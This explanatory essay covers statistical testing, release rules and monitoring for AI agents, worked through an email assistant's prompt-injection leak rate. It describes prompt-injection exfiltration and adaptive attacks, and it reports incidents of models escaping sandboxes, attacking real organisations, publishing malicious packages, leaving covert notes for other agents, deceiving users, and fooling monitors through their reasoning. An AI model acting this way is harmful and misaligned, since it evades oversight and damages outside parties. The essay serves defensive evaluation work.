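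The worst email in a test of 100 is also unlikely to be the worst the assistant will ever receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that behaves safely in a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful output and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them use a small test to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries. Such forecasts should help with requests that resemble those in the test, but are less likely to help against someone who invents a new kind of attack, because extrapolation requires future queries to come from the same source as the tested ones.

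### When the grader is wrong

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. The email assistant's grader may come close to this, since a simple rule can search the mail log for the price list and an outside address. Judging whether a written answer is harmful is much harder, and testers with thousands of outputs usually use another language model for it.

Suppose the assistant really leaks in 1 per cent of runs, and the grader catches 90 per cent of leaks but also flags 2 per cent of safe runs. The measured rate will on average be

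0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

Nearly 70 per cent of the flagged runs are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is low, but 99 runs in every 100 have no leak, so false alarms outnumber real leaks. The same grader would distort the results only slightly in a test where half the runs fail.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe runs, independently of one another, and the tester counts an email as successful when at least one of its 50 runs is flagged, then about 64 per cent of emails would appear to succeed against a perfectly safe assistant.

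With known error rates, Dana can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2), which gives back the 1 per cent. In practice she has to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing their labels with the grader's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and this sample.

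The labelled sample may need to be large. Suppose the grader flags 29 of 1,000 runs, and Dana's colleagues have labelled 100 leaks and 100 safe runs. By the formula from Lee and colleagues, the true leak rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 4 per cent. Another thousand test runs would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the grader's false-alarm rate. If her colleagues label 2,000 safe runs instead of 100, the upper limit falls to about 2.6 per cent. When failures are rare, the effort should go into labelling safe runs.

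The correction also needs a reasonably good grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the grader's catch rate approaches its false-alarm rate. If a grader flags 60 per cent of failures and 50 per cent of safe runs, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

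A grader's error rates can also change from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a grader that is right 80 per cent of the time on each of two systems, both of which have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. Its mistakes differ between the two, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent. A team that checked its grader on last year's model therefore can't assume the results apply to a new one.

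*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that automated graders can be unreliable. It audited them on outputs from four openly available models under several kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, to be harmful. (The paper prints 78 per cent, apparently because two figures were swapped, and elsewhere gives the total as 6,442.) Four other graders, tested on a balanced selection of these outputs, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Agreement between graders was not a reliable sign that they were right, so using a panel of them does not solve the problem.

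Automated graders can still be useful. The researchers left out everything the first grader had marked safe, including many plain refusals that any competent grader would classify correctly, so their result describes the difficult cases. But success rates depend on those cases, and the audit found that false alarms most inflated the success rates of attacks that rely on many attempts. A team that uses a model as its grader should have a person read at least some of the flagged runs, and when there are only 29, a person can read them all.

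### Estimating a rate and searching for an attack

Everything above treats the test emails as a sample from a larger collection, but a real attacker sends something, looks at what happened, changes it and tries again. Researchers call such attacks adaptive. A test with a fixed set of attacks can miss the danger almost entirely. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), two defences against prompt injection let through as little as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95 per cent once the attacks adapted to them.

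The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is usually smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack against each of several defences. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. With a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

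Adaptive attacks can also reverse the ranking of two defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for agents that browse the web. When the attacks adapted, their success rate rose from 15.9 to 80.6 per cent against one defence, but only from 70.4 to 74.1 per cent against another. A company that relied on the fixed test would have chosen the first defence, which was slightly worse against adaptive attacks.

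Adapting to a defence does not always help an attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the agent's own model. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. The researchers rightly limit their claim to the one adaptive attack they wrote, which they ran three times. The average also includes an application in which attacks never succeeded without a defence, so results from that application could not show any benefit from Progent.

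A failed search for attacks is hard to interpret because it gives no equivalent of the 1 per cent bound. Dana's 300 clean runs support that bound only for attacks from the same source as her test emails. A red team that tries 300 ideas has not drawn them at random from all possible attacks, so its failure may mean that the defence is strong or that the team lacked time or imagination. When two red teams report different results, the one that found more may just have had a larger budget.

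A successful search proves that a dangerous email exists, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary employees will encounter one. The success rate during the search also exaggerates how well the email works. If a red team tries 1,000 equally effective wordings once each against assistant B, about ten will cause a leak by chance. The team should pick its best candidates, stop changing them, and measure each one's success rate in fresh runs with a grader it has checked.

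Dana needs both kinds of test. She can rerun a fixed set of emails whenever someone changes the assistant's instructions, and use the rate to notice when something has become worse. The search needs people who have ideas she hasn't tried and time to adapt their attacks. A central red team that has attacked other assistants is more likely to have both.

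## Release rules when failures have a rate

Once Dana has measured the assistant's failure rate, somebody has to decide whether to release it to 1,000 employees. The 2 per cent rate she found would be tolerable for some failures and far too high for others.

### From a rate to a decision

Suppose a line hidden in an email could make a company's AI assistant accept an unwanted meeting, send the price list to a stranger, or send out customers' letters. An employee can cancel the meeting in seconds. Nobody can recall the price list, but a second leak does little further damage, so the company should ask how likely it is that at least one attempt succeeds. Every leak of customers' letters adds to the damage because each mailbox holds different people's correspondence, so the company also needs to know how many leaks to expect.

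Both figures depend on how many people use the assistant. If a stranger emails all 1,000 employees and each email has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, about 20 mailboxes will leak and the stranger will almost certainly get the price list. If only 20 volunteers have the assistant, the chance of the stranger getting the list falls to about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰), which is still a high risk from one afternoon's emails.

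Unlike an accident, an attack can be repeated deliberately. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people instead of breaking code, and point out that attackers can probe a model until they find where it starts to misbehave. If the mail server held back a sender's messages after ten that look alike, the stranger's chance of success would fall from near certainty to about 18 per cent. The stranger could then change the wording or the address, so the limit would mostly delay the attack.

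Now suppose the company will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of losing the price list to a campaign of 1,000 emails. The highest tolerable leak rate, p, follows from

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.005%

or about one leak in 20,000 runs. Dana would need some 58,000 clean runs to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, and they would cover only emails like the ones she had tested. It is much easier to make sure that the assistant can't send the price list to a stranger at all.

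### Controls outside the model

The company could program its mail server to refuse any message from the assistant to an outside address. In Dana's test, the model would still try to send the price list in about 2 runs out of 100, but the server would refuse each time, so the model's error rate would matter less than the consequences of an error.

Because the server applies a fixed rule, one attempt is normally enough to check a route, and Dana can spend her time looking for routes that nobody has closed. One is the kind of web link that EchoLeak used, which a check on outgoing mail wouldn't detect. The assistant could also send a colleague the price list with a note asking them to forward it to a "customer", and the server would deliver the message because it stays inside the company.

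Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its task requires. If the assistant has no permission to open the price list, it can't leak the list by any route, including those Dana hasn't thought of. But few useful programs can work with such narrow permissions. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on commands run by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex can edit files in the project folder, apart from some sensitive settings. It can also read most of what its user can read, because the tools that build software need files from all over the computer. This means it may be able to read access keys stored outside the project folder. OpenAI blocks network access by default so that Codex can't upload what it reads, but this also prevents it from downloading components that a programmer legitimately needs.

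Some harm remains possible within these limits. In OpenAI's example, Codex could tamper with a project's own copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. If the user's editor runs that copy on every save, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox.

A network block can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration fault in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the earlier Hugging Face break-in showed why it should not rely on sandboxes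 alone.

A gap in a control lets through every attempt that reaches it until someone closes the gap. Dana should therefore report the two refused requests as well as the absence of leaks. If someone misconfigures the mail server, the company's leak rate returns to 2 per cent. For its own continuously running agents, OpenAI combines measures including a sandbox, an identity for each agent and records of its activity.

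Human approval makes the software wait until a person agrees to an action. It works only if the person reads the request, and each harmless request makes that less likely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have needed the user's approval. An automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720, so a person with the same standards would have approved about a hundred requests for each one refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to a mode with no such restrictions, which leaves them less safe than a looser rule would have. The email assistant could ask for approval only before it writes to an address the employee has never used, so that requests stay rare enough to read.

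All these controls make the assistant less useful. If it can write only to colleagues, it can't answer customers, and the company may have wanted it for that. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter requirements for research environments took substantial engineering work and delayed research. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Such monitoring relies partly on models, so, unlike the mail server's rule, it has a failure rate.

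### No failures in 300 runs

For unwanted meetings, however, the company can reasonably rely on a rate, because the assistant has to be able to accept invitations and a mistake does little harm. Suppose the company considers a failure rate of 0.5 per cent acceptable and 1 per cent too high, and requires 300 runs without a failure before release.

By the same calculation as for Dana's clean runs, a version with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes about 5 per cent of the time, so the rule rarely lets a bad version through. But it also rejects about 78 per cent of versions with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, which the company would be happy to release.

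A team whose acceptable version has just failed will want to run the test again. If the company allows up to five attempts and counts the first clean one, the version at 1 per cent now passes about 22 per cent of the time. With no limit on attempts, it would always pass eventually, after about 20 attempts on average.

The table compares the chance of passing under these two rules with two alternatives.

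| Release rule | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 runs | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| The same test, up to five attempts | 22% | 72% | 99.9% |
| No failures in 300 runs, or one failure and then 300 clean runs | 6% | 30% | 91% |
| At most 17 failures in 2,550 runs | 5% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The third rule also gives a version a second chance, but only if it failed exactly once, and the company decides this before anyone has seen a result. This makes very good versions much more likely to pass while barely helping bad ones. The last rule is the best at distinguishing a 0.5 per cent failure rate from a 1 per cent rate, but it takes more than eight times as many runs as the first. Executives may dislike a rule that tolerates 17 failures, although a version with a 1 per cent failure rate is no more likely to pass it than to pass "no failures in 300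 runs".

Published rules don't always make their error rates this visible. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, requires every safety case in a test to pass all of its 3 to 5 trials, on the grounds that one prohibited action in five trials would still be a breach in real use. But if an attack email works 10 per cent of the time, the agent will still pass all five trials in 59 per cent of tests. The rule's strictness comes mostly from the number of emails. Sixty emails with five trials each make 300 runs, and if all the emails have the same failure rate, this is the same rule as "no failures in 300 runs".

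The method also adds regression cases, which are tests made from earlier failures, and never removes them. This stops old faults from returning unnoticed, but it makes the rule harder to pass each month, even for an assistant that has not changed. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 runs passes a collection of 60 emails 74 per cent of the time, but passes one of 200 emails only 37 per cent of the time. Whoever maintains the collection should adjust the rule as the collection grows, or teams will look for reasons to delete emails from it.

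Some test results are inconclusive. One failure in 300 runs, for example, is compatible with a true rate of either 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a testing method for agents in which an automated gate releases a version if the tests pass and cover enough of the agent's behaviour, blocks it if they fail, and refers inconclusive results to a person. OpenAI's rule for monitoring alerts is more cautious. Help Net Security reports that when an alert suggests a serious breach, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This stricter default makes sense for an agent that may already be attacking something, but it would be excessive for a failure such as unwanted meetings.

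The product team can safely run the test itself if software logs every attempt and nobody can discard one. The team should not set the pass mark, the number of runs or the number of attempts, because it wants to launch and each of these changes a version's chance of passing. A team can also gain extra attempts by rewording the assistant's instructions after each failure and calling the result a new version. If the rewording makes no difference, five such versions give the 1 per cent assistant the same 22 per cent chance of passing as five reruns. Whoever sets the rule therefore needs to see the failed versions too. They should also know how many good versions the rule rejects, because a company that keeps rejecting acceptable products will soon start granting exceptions.

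### Safety cases

A release usually depends on several controls and tests, and someone has to judge whether together they are enough. One method is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

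For the email assistant, the main claim might be that no stranger can obtain a company file by sending an email. Three supporting claims could be that the mail server refuses outside addresses, that the software removes web links from the assistant's output, and that the assistant can open only its user's files. Dana would attach evidence to each, such as the list of permissions and the results of her attempts to get past the server. A reviewer could point out that a colleague might still forward the price list to the "customer", which would make the main claim false even though all three supporting claims were true.

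OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. OpenAI suggests limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and blocking progress when a model exceeds the limit. It also recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

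The proposal goes further than most on who decides. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. That gives people who want the run to go ahead a personal reason to make it safe, but it may also give them a reason to play down an incident.

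The full proposal would also require written dissents and an account of the remaining risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the proposal a good aspirational list. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that the power is not held at only one level of management, and he would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it. He doubts that even doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

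By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced the safety cases it had earlier proposed. It said that a model must also pass a safety review before each new stage, and that these requirements slow its releases. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI describes the outside assessments that began that month as "complementing our safety cases".

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a real safety case, which argues that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or work covertly towards aims of its own. People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They found the main claim underspecified and the decisions it was meant to support unclear. The claim was about abilities the model did not have, but the evaluations recorded what it did in specific tasks. Dana's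 clean runs have the same weakness as evidence about every possible stranger. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which are tougher than those for research, so the result is less damning than the list of faults suggests.

They also found too little assurance about the organisation and its procedures. This matters when outputs vary, because a record of 300 clean runs looks the same whether it came from the first attempt or the fifth, but a record from a fifth attempt is much weaker evidence. A safety case should therefore include the log of all attempts and identify who could change the rule.

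### Who should do which part

No large AI company appears to have published a detailed division of this work between central and embedded staff. The closest thing is the split between advisers and decision-makers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also has a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家 reports that it is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to provide its own off switch. The division proposed below is inferred from how release rules behave and what each group knows, not from a comparison of companies.

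Embedded staff should write most of the test cases, because they know which tools the assistant uses and what its users ask it to do. For example, the test cases in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) come from records of real internal use, unusual cases found during trials, and attacks written by the development team. A central team should add attacks that the builders are unlikely to think of, such as ones that worked on other products. It should also keep some of its cases secret so that nobody can tune the assistant to pass them.

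Test cases should also check a property that must hold in every run, such as "no file goes to an outside address", instead of expecting particular words. This is called property-based testing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists it among the useful foundations for testing agents, but says there is still no comprehensive framework for handling their variation.

The central team should own the grader. Checking a grader takes labelled examples and some statistics, which few product teams have time for, and a team close to launch may be tempted to redefine a failure after seeing the results. Dana still has to supply the product's own rules, such as the one that allows invoices to go to the outside accountant, and she should write them down before the test. If she disputes a result, the central team can decide and record why, so that the next product gets the same treatment.

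Run budgets should have a centrally set minimum that rises with the severity of the failure. Under a rule of "no failures", a team is more likely to pass if it tests less. With 100 runs instead of 300, the version that fails 1 per cent of the time passes 37 per cent of the time. The money for the minimum should come from a central budget, so that the product team saves nothing by cutting runs. Dana can add runs where she distrusts the design.

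Pressure to finish quickly can come from the top of a company. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Under a central minimum, the executives could still have gone ahead, but they would have had to overrule it openly.

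The central team should propose thresholds, and the person with the power to stop a release should approve them before testing starts. Embedded staff should supply the facts about exposure, since a threshold that suits unwanted meetings would be reckless for customers' letters. A company can also require each version to be no worse than the last. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI cancelled the model's release. Comparing versions is easy to explain, but it should supplement a fixed limit, because quality can fall over several releases if each decline is too small for the test to detect.

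Someone on the product team should own retests, because that team will know first when somebody adds a tool or rewrites the instructions. The central team can set the release software to require a new test after any change to the model, its instructions or its permissions. The central team should also order retests when it learns of a new attack elsewhere. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that an attack that is fairly harmless today could become devastating tomorrow.

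A model's abilities can be a reason to check again. When OpenAI determined that Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, it required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving them and kept many of those workloads paused until they complied. A repair should also lead to a retest. To check a new monitoring system for long-running agents, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

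A named executive outside the product team should sign each exception and give it an expiry date. Dana should write the request and attach every failed test, and the central team should add its opinion. Neither should be able to grant an exception, because Dana's colleagues would press her for one in the week before the launch, and the central team would be accepting risks on behalf of a business it doesn't run. OpenAI's proposed vetoes for training runs are stricter, because one refusal is enough to block a run. The company should also count a launch as an exception if somebody approved it despite inconclusive results. If half of its launches need an exception, either the threshold is wrong or nobody is taking it seriously.

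## Reports, repairs and monitoring after release

Tests before release cover only the emails somebody thought to try. Suppose an outside researcher with a test account reports a weakness after the company releases its assistant. One of her emails can make the assistant copy part of a customer's letter into a web link, which sends the text to her server. It worked in 4 of her 100 attempts.

### Recording and reproducing the failure

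A report on ordinary software lists the steps that cause the fault, and anyone who follows them will normally see it. Here the same steps usually produce a harmless summary, so Dana needs a much fuller record:

- the exact email, including its hidden text and formatting
- the date, and the versions of the model, its instructions and the surrounding software
- settings such as the temperature, and the seed if there is one
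- everything the model received during the run, including search results, saved notes and each tool's reply
- the number of attempts, including those in which nothing happened, and the rule for counting a failure

The researcher can supply the email and the number of attempts. Most of the other information exists only in the company's logs, if the company keeps them long enough. These logs contain customers' letters, so they need at least as much protection as the mailboxes.

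Dana then tries to reproduce the leak. If the true rate is 4 per cent and she sends the email ten times, there is a 66 per cent chance that she will see no leak (0.96¹⁰). A company that closes a report after ten harmless runs would dismiss about two thirds of real weaknesses like this one. She needs 74 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak.

If the logs contain a complete failed run, she can also replay it from the step just before the leak. Replays can show whether the behaviour in a single recorded run is typical. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a research model that broke into a real company's system during a test, then stopped once its written reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that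 point, the model stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

Replays also have limits. In Anthropic's experiments, another model simulated the tools' replies, and a model that starts from a record full of attacks may continue them. The 5.5 per cent is therefore a rough figure, but it is enough to show that the original run should not be treated as typical.

### Bug bounties and severity

Bug bounty rules differ on which AI weaknesses they cover and how reliably an attack must work. OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 with a rule that attacks hijacking an agent through someone else's text must be reproducible at least half the time. Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that leak data or tamper with a victim's account, but complaints about the content of a model's answers go through ordinary feedback.

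A threshold of one half saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would exclude the researcher's email, which works only 4 per cent of the time. An attacker who sent the email 17 times would still have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50 per cent). A company could instead ask reporters to log every attempt, and base the reward on the damage a persistent attacker could do.

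Dana should rate the weakness in the same way, starting with the damage, which is serious because each mailbox holds different customers' letters. She should then ask how many attempts an attacker gets. If nothing limits them, a 4 per cent success rate is hardly a reason to lower the grade, since an email to all 1,000 employees would cause leaks from about 40 mailboxes. She should also search the logs for similar links to unknown servers, in case somebody found the weakness before the researcher did.

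### Choosing a repair

Different teams control the possible repairs, so the person who receives the report often can't make the best one.

| Repair | Who usually controls it | Effect on the leak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove web links from the assistant's output | Product team | Closes this route in every run, unless the rule has a gap | Employees lose useful links |
| Filter incoming email | Central security team | Stops some attacks | Attackers reword their emails, and the filter blocks some harmless ones |
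| Change the model's instructions | Product team | Lowers the rate | The effect can fade during a long run |
| Retrain the model | The company that trains it | Can lower the rate for many attacks | Slow, and can change other behaviour |

Removing the links is the obvious choice because it needs no cooperation from the supplier, and the product team could probably do it the same day. The company should still send the report to the supplier, because the supplier's other customers may have the same weakness.

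Changing the instructions is just as quick, but the model may follow them less reliably as a run goes on. In Anthropic's replays of a run by its model Claude Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had received, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. A tester who checks new instructions only in short runs would overestimate how well they work.

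Retraining takes longer, and its effects are harder to judge. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later comparison, training with more of them reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 10 is worst.

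The released version's slightly worse score could have been due to chance, or to a real decline that the tests were too imprecise to confirm. Teams face the same ambiguity whenever they compare a repaired model with the old one.

If the damage is serious, the company should switch off the affected feature while it works on a repair. OpenAI did something similar after limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access, then built new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

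### Checking that the repair worked

Suppose an engineer changes the model's instructions, sends the researcher's email 20 times and sees no leak. If the change did nothing at all, the chance of this result would be

0.96²⁰ ≈ 44%

An engineer who tries three useless repairs and tests each one this way has an 83 per cent chance that at least one will look successful. The number of clean runs, n, that a useless repair would pass less than 5 per cent of the time follows from

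0.96ⁿ < 0.05, so n = 74

This is the same number Dana needed to reproduce the leak, because both calculations show how long a 4 per cent weakness can stay hidden by chance.

Seventy-four clean runs may not be enough, because the researcher's 4 per cent is an estimate. With 4 leaks in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.6 per cent, in which case Dana would need about 190 clean runs. She should keep the unrepaired version so that she can send it the email more times and get a more precise estimate.

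Clean runs are also a poor way to tell a complete repair from a partial one. A change that only halves the rate, to 2 per cent, will still produce 74 clean runs in a row 22 per cent of the time. The 74 clean runs are therefore evidence that the repair had some effect, but the repaired assistant must still meet the company's release rule.

If the repair removes web links, Dana can confirm that it works with a few attempts and spend the rest of her time on variations, such as an image that loads from the researcher's server, which might also send the text out. Whichever repair she tests, she should add the email to the fixed set that she reruns after each change.

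### Watching for drift

A repair that depends on the model's behaviour may stop working when the supplier updates the model. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions*, Pierguido Iezzi, cybersecurity director at Zenita Group, recommends pinning the model (staying on a fixed version) and keeping a dated log of every approved change. If the assistant's behaviour changes and no log entry explains it, a person should investigate.

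After each accepted update, the team measures the assistant's normal failure rates again, so that later alerts are based on the current version's rates. New models appear about every six to eight weeks, so the team has to do this regularly. Iezzi says nobody on his side has tested the approach against a live attacker.

Pinning doesn't protect a customer from faults in the supplier's servers. Three such faults made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and the company identified them only after many complaints from users. Employees should therefore have an easy way to tell the security team when they notice the email assistant behaving oddly.

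A drift alert needs a threshold, which is hard to choose when outputs vary between runs. Suppose that every night Dana sends an old test email 100 times, and that this email is known to cause a leak in 2 per cent of runs.

| Alert when at least | False alarms per year | Chance of an alert on any night if the rate rises to 4% | If it rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs leak | About 51 | 57% | 96% |
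| 6 runs leak | About 6 | 21% | 82% |

With the higher threshold, she would wait almost five nights on average to learn that the rate had doubled. The lower one would cut the average wait to less than two nights, but she would investigate a false alarm nearly every week. More runs per night would reduce both the wait and the false alarms, but would cost more.

### False alarms and staff time

Nightly tests can't detect a new attack on an employee's mailbox, but a company can run a classifier that checks the assistant's actions as they happen. In August 2026, Anthropic built one that detects attempts to get out of a test environment. It blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring after the fact is cheaper and can use a slower, more careful model, but it can't stop an action the assistant has already taken, such as sending a letter.

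Either kind of monitor can produce more alerts than people can read. Suppose the 1,000 employees each start 20 runs a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them, or 100 runs a day. Reviewing these false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, which is more than a full day's work for two people. If a real attack comes once a week, reviewers will dismiss about 500 harmless alerts for each real one, and they may dismiss the real one too.

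Companies increasingly use models to sort alerts. Help Net Security reports that AI systems sort almost all alerts at OpenAI, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. Automated sorting saves time, but an alert that the software wrongly dismisses may never reach a person. Someone on the central security team should therefore regularly read a random sample of dismissed alerts.

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own records for signs of internet access, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million. Anthropic had Claude review these, which would have taken a person about 85 working years at one minute per transcript.

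### How Anthropic found its incidents

An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environments from which Claude models had reached the open internet and attacked real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and had told them in its prompts that they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

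Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped its security tests the same day and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those transcripts. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

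US congressman Greg Casar criticised the delay before he could have known about the January incident. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether the company could now confirm that there were only three incidents, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

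Each company could have assumed that the other was watching the network logs. Anthropic's July report says that neither company knew about the open connection, and blames a misunderstanding between them. It acknowledges that both could have checked the internet connections beforehand and reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It doesn't say whose job this was, but it says Anthropic is making repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

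Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three incidents occurred in six runs, so a random 1 per cent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of those six.

Anthropic's audit before release also gave no warning, because it had never included a security exercise that showed signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved by permitted means. Anthropic has since added one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, since the test software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models did serious harm, their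 written reasoning also correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

### Would the monitors have worked?

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents it found. The results depended heavily on each monitor's purpose.

The classifiers that guard Anthropic's released models against misuse in cyberattacks would have blocked all three attacks, but they flag so much legitimate security work that Anthropic switches them off for these tests. A classifier from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

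A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about half. But the monitor caught the research model's attack only through the reasoning, in which the model acknowledged the harm. Companies should therefore probably monitor their agents' actions both with and without the reasoning.

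### The warnings that OpenAI had

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the Hugging Face break-in. During training and tests, OpenAI's agents had used a shared software service to leave notes for each other, and had also found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes several times when staff noticed some of this.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
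| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline and made repairs, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
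| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

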